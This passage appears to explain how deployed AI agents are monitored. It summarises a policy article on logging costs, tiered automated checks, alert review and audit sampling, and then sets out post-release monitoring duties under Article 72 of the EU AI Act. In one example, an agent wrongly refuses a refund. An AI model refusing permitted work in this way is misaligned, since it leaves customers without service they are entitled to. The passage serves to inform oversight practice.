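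In *We Can’t Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here’s What It Will Take*, an article for Tech Policy Press, Srikumar and Nguyen (2026) describe the difficulty of monitoring agents that a bank uses to accept new clients. Recording every model call and tool result soon becomes impractical, and several companies hold the records and don't share them. Automatic checks also need computing power. One type of Anthropic check added 23% to the cost of running a model, but the company reduced that to about 1% by applying a simple check to everything and the expensive one only to suspicious cases. People still have to review the alerts, and false alarms can overwhelm them.

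Srikumar and Nguyen recommend monitoring high-stakes uses more closely and recording less detail about the rest. The shop could run simple payment checks on every request and have a judge model read the disputes. It still needs full traces for its random audit sample, including requests that seemed safe, to check whether they were.

Restricting what agents can do prevents particular harms more dependably than watching them, and some people think it is the better approach. Srikumar and Nguyen reply that restrictions work only against failures someone predicted. For example, the shop's payment limit stops the agent from issuing a $350 refund, but not from wrongly refusing one.

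### What EU law requires after release

Article 72 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to monitor them after release. A provider is broadly the organisation that develops a system, or has it developed, and supplies it or puts it into use under its own name. The provider must set up and document a monitoring system in proportion to the technology and its risks. The monitoring must be based on a written plan, which is part of the technical documentation.

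The provider must actively and systematically collect, document and analyse relevant data on the system's performance throughout its lifetime, to check that the system still meets the Act's requirements for high-risk systems. The data can come from the organisations using the system or from other sources. Where relevant, the provider must also analyse how the system interacts with other AI systems.

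Because the EU has postponed the main requirements for high-risk systems, the monitoring duty will probably have little practical effect before December 2027. Article 72 doesn't set a sample size, an error rate or an interval between checks. A provider could include a weekly random audit and an alarm rule in its plan, but it would have to choose and justify the numbers itself.
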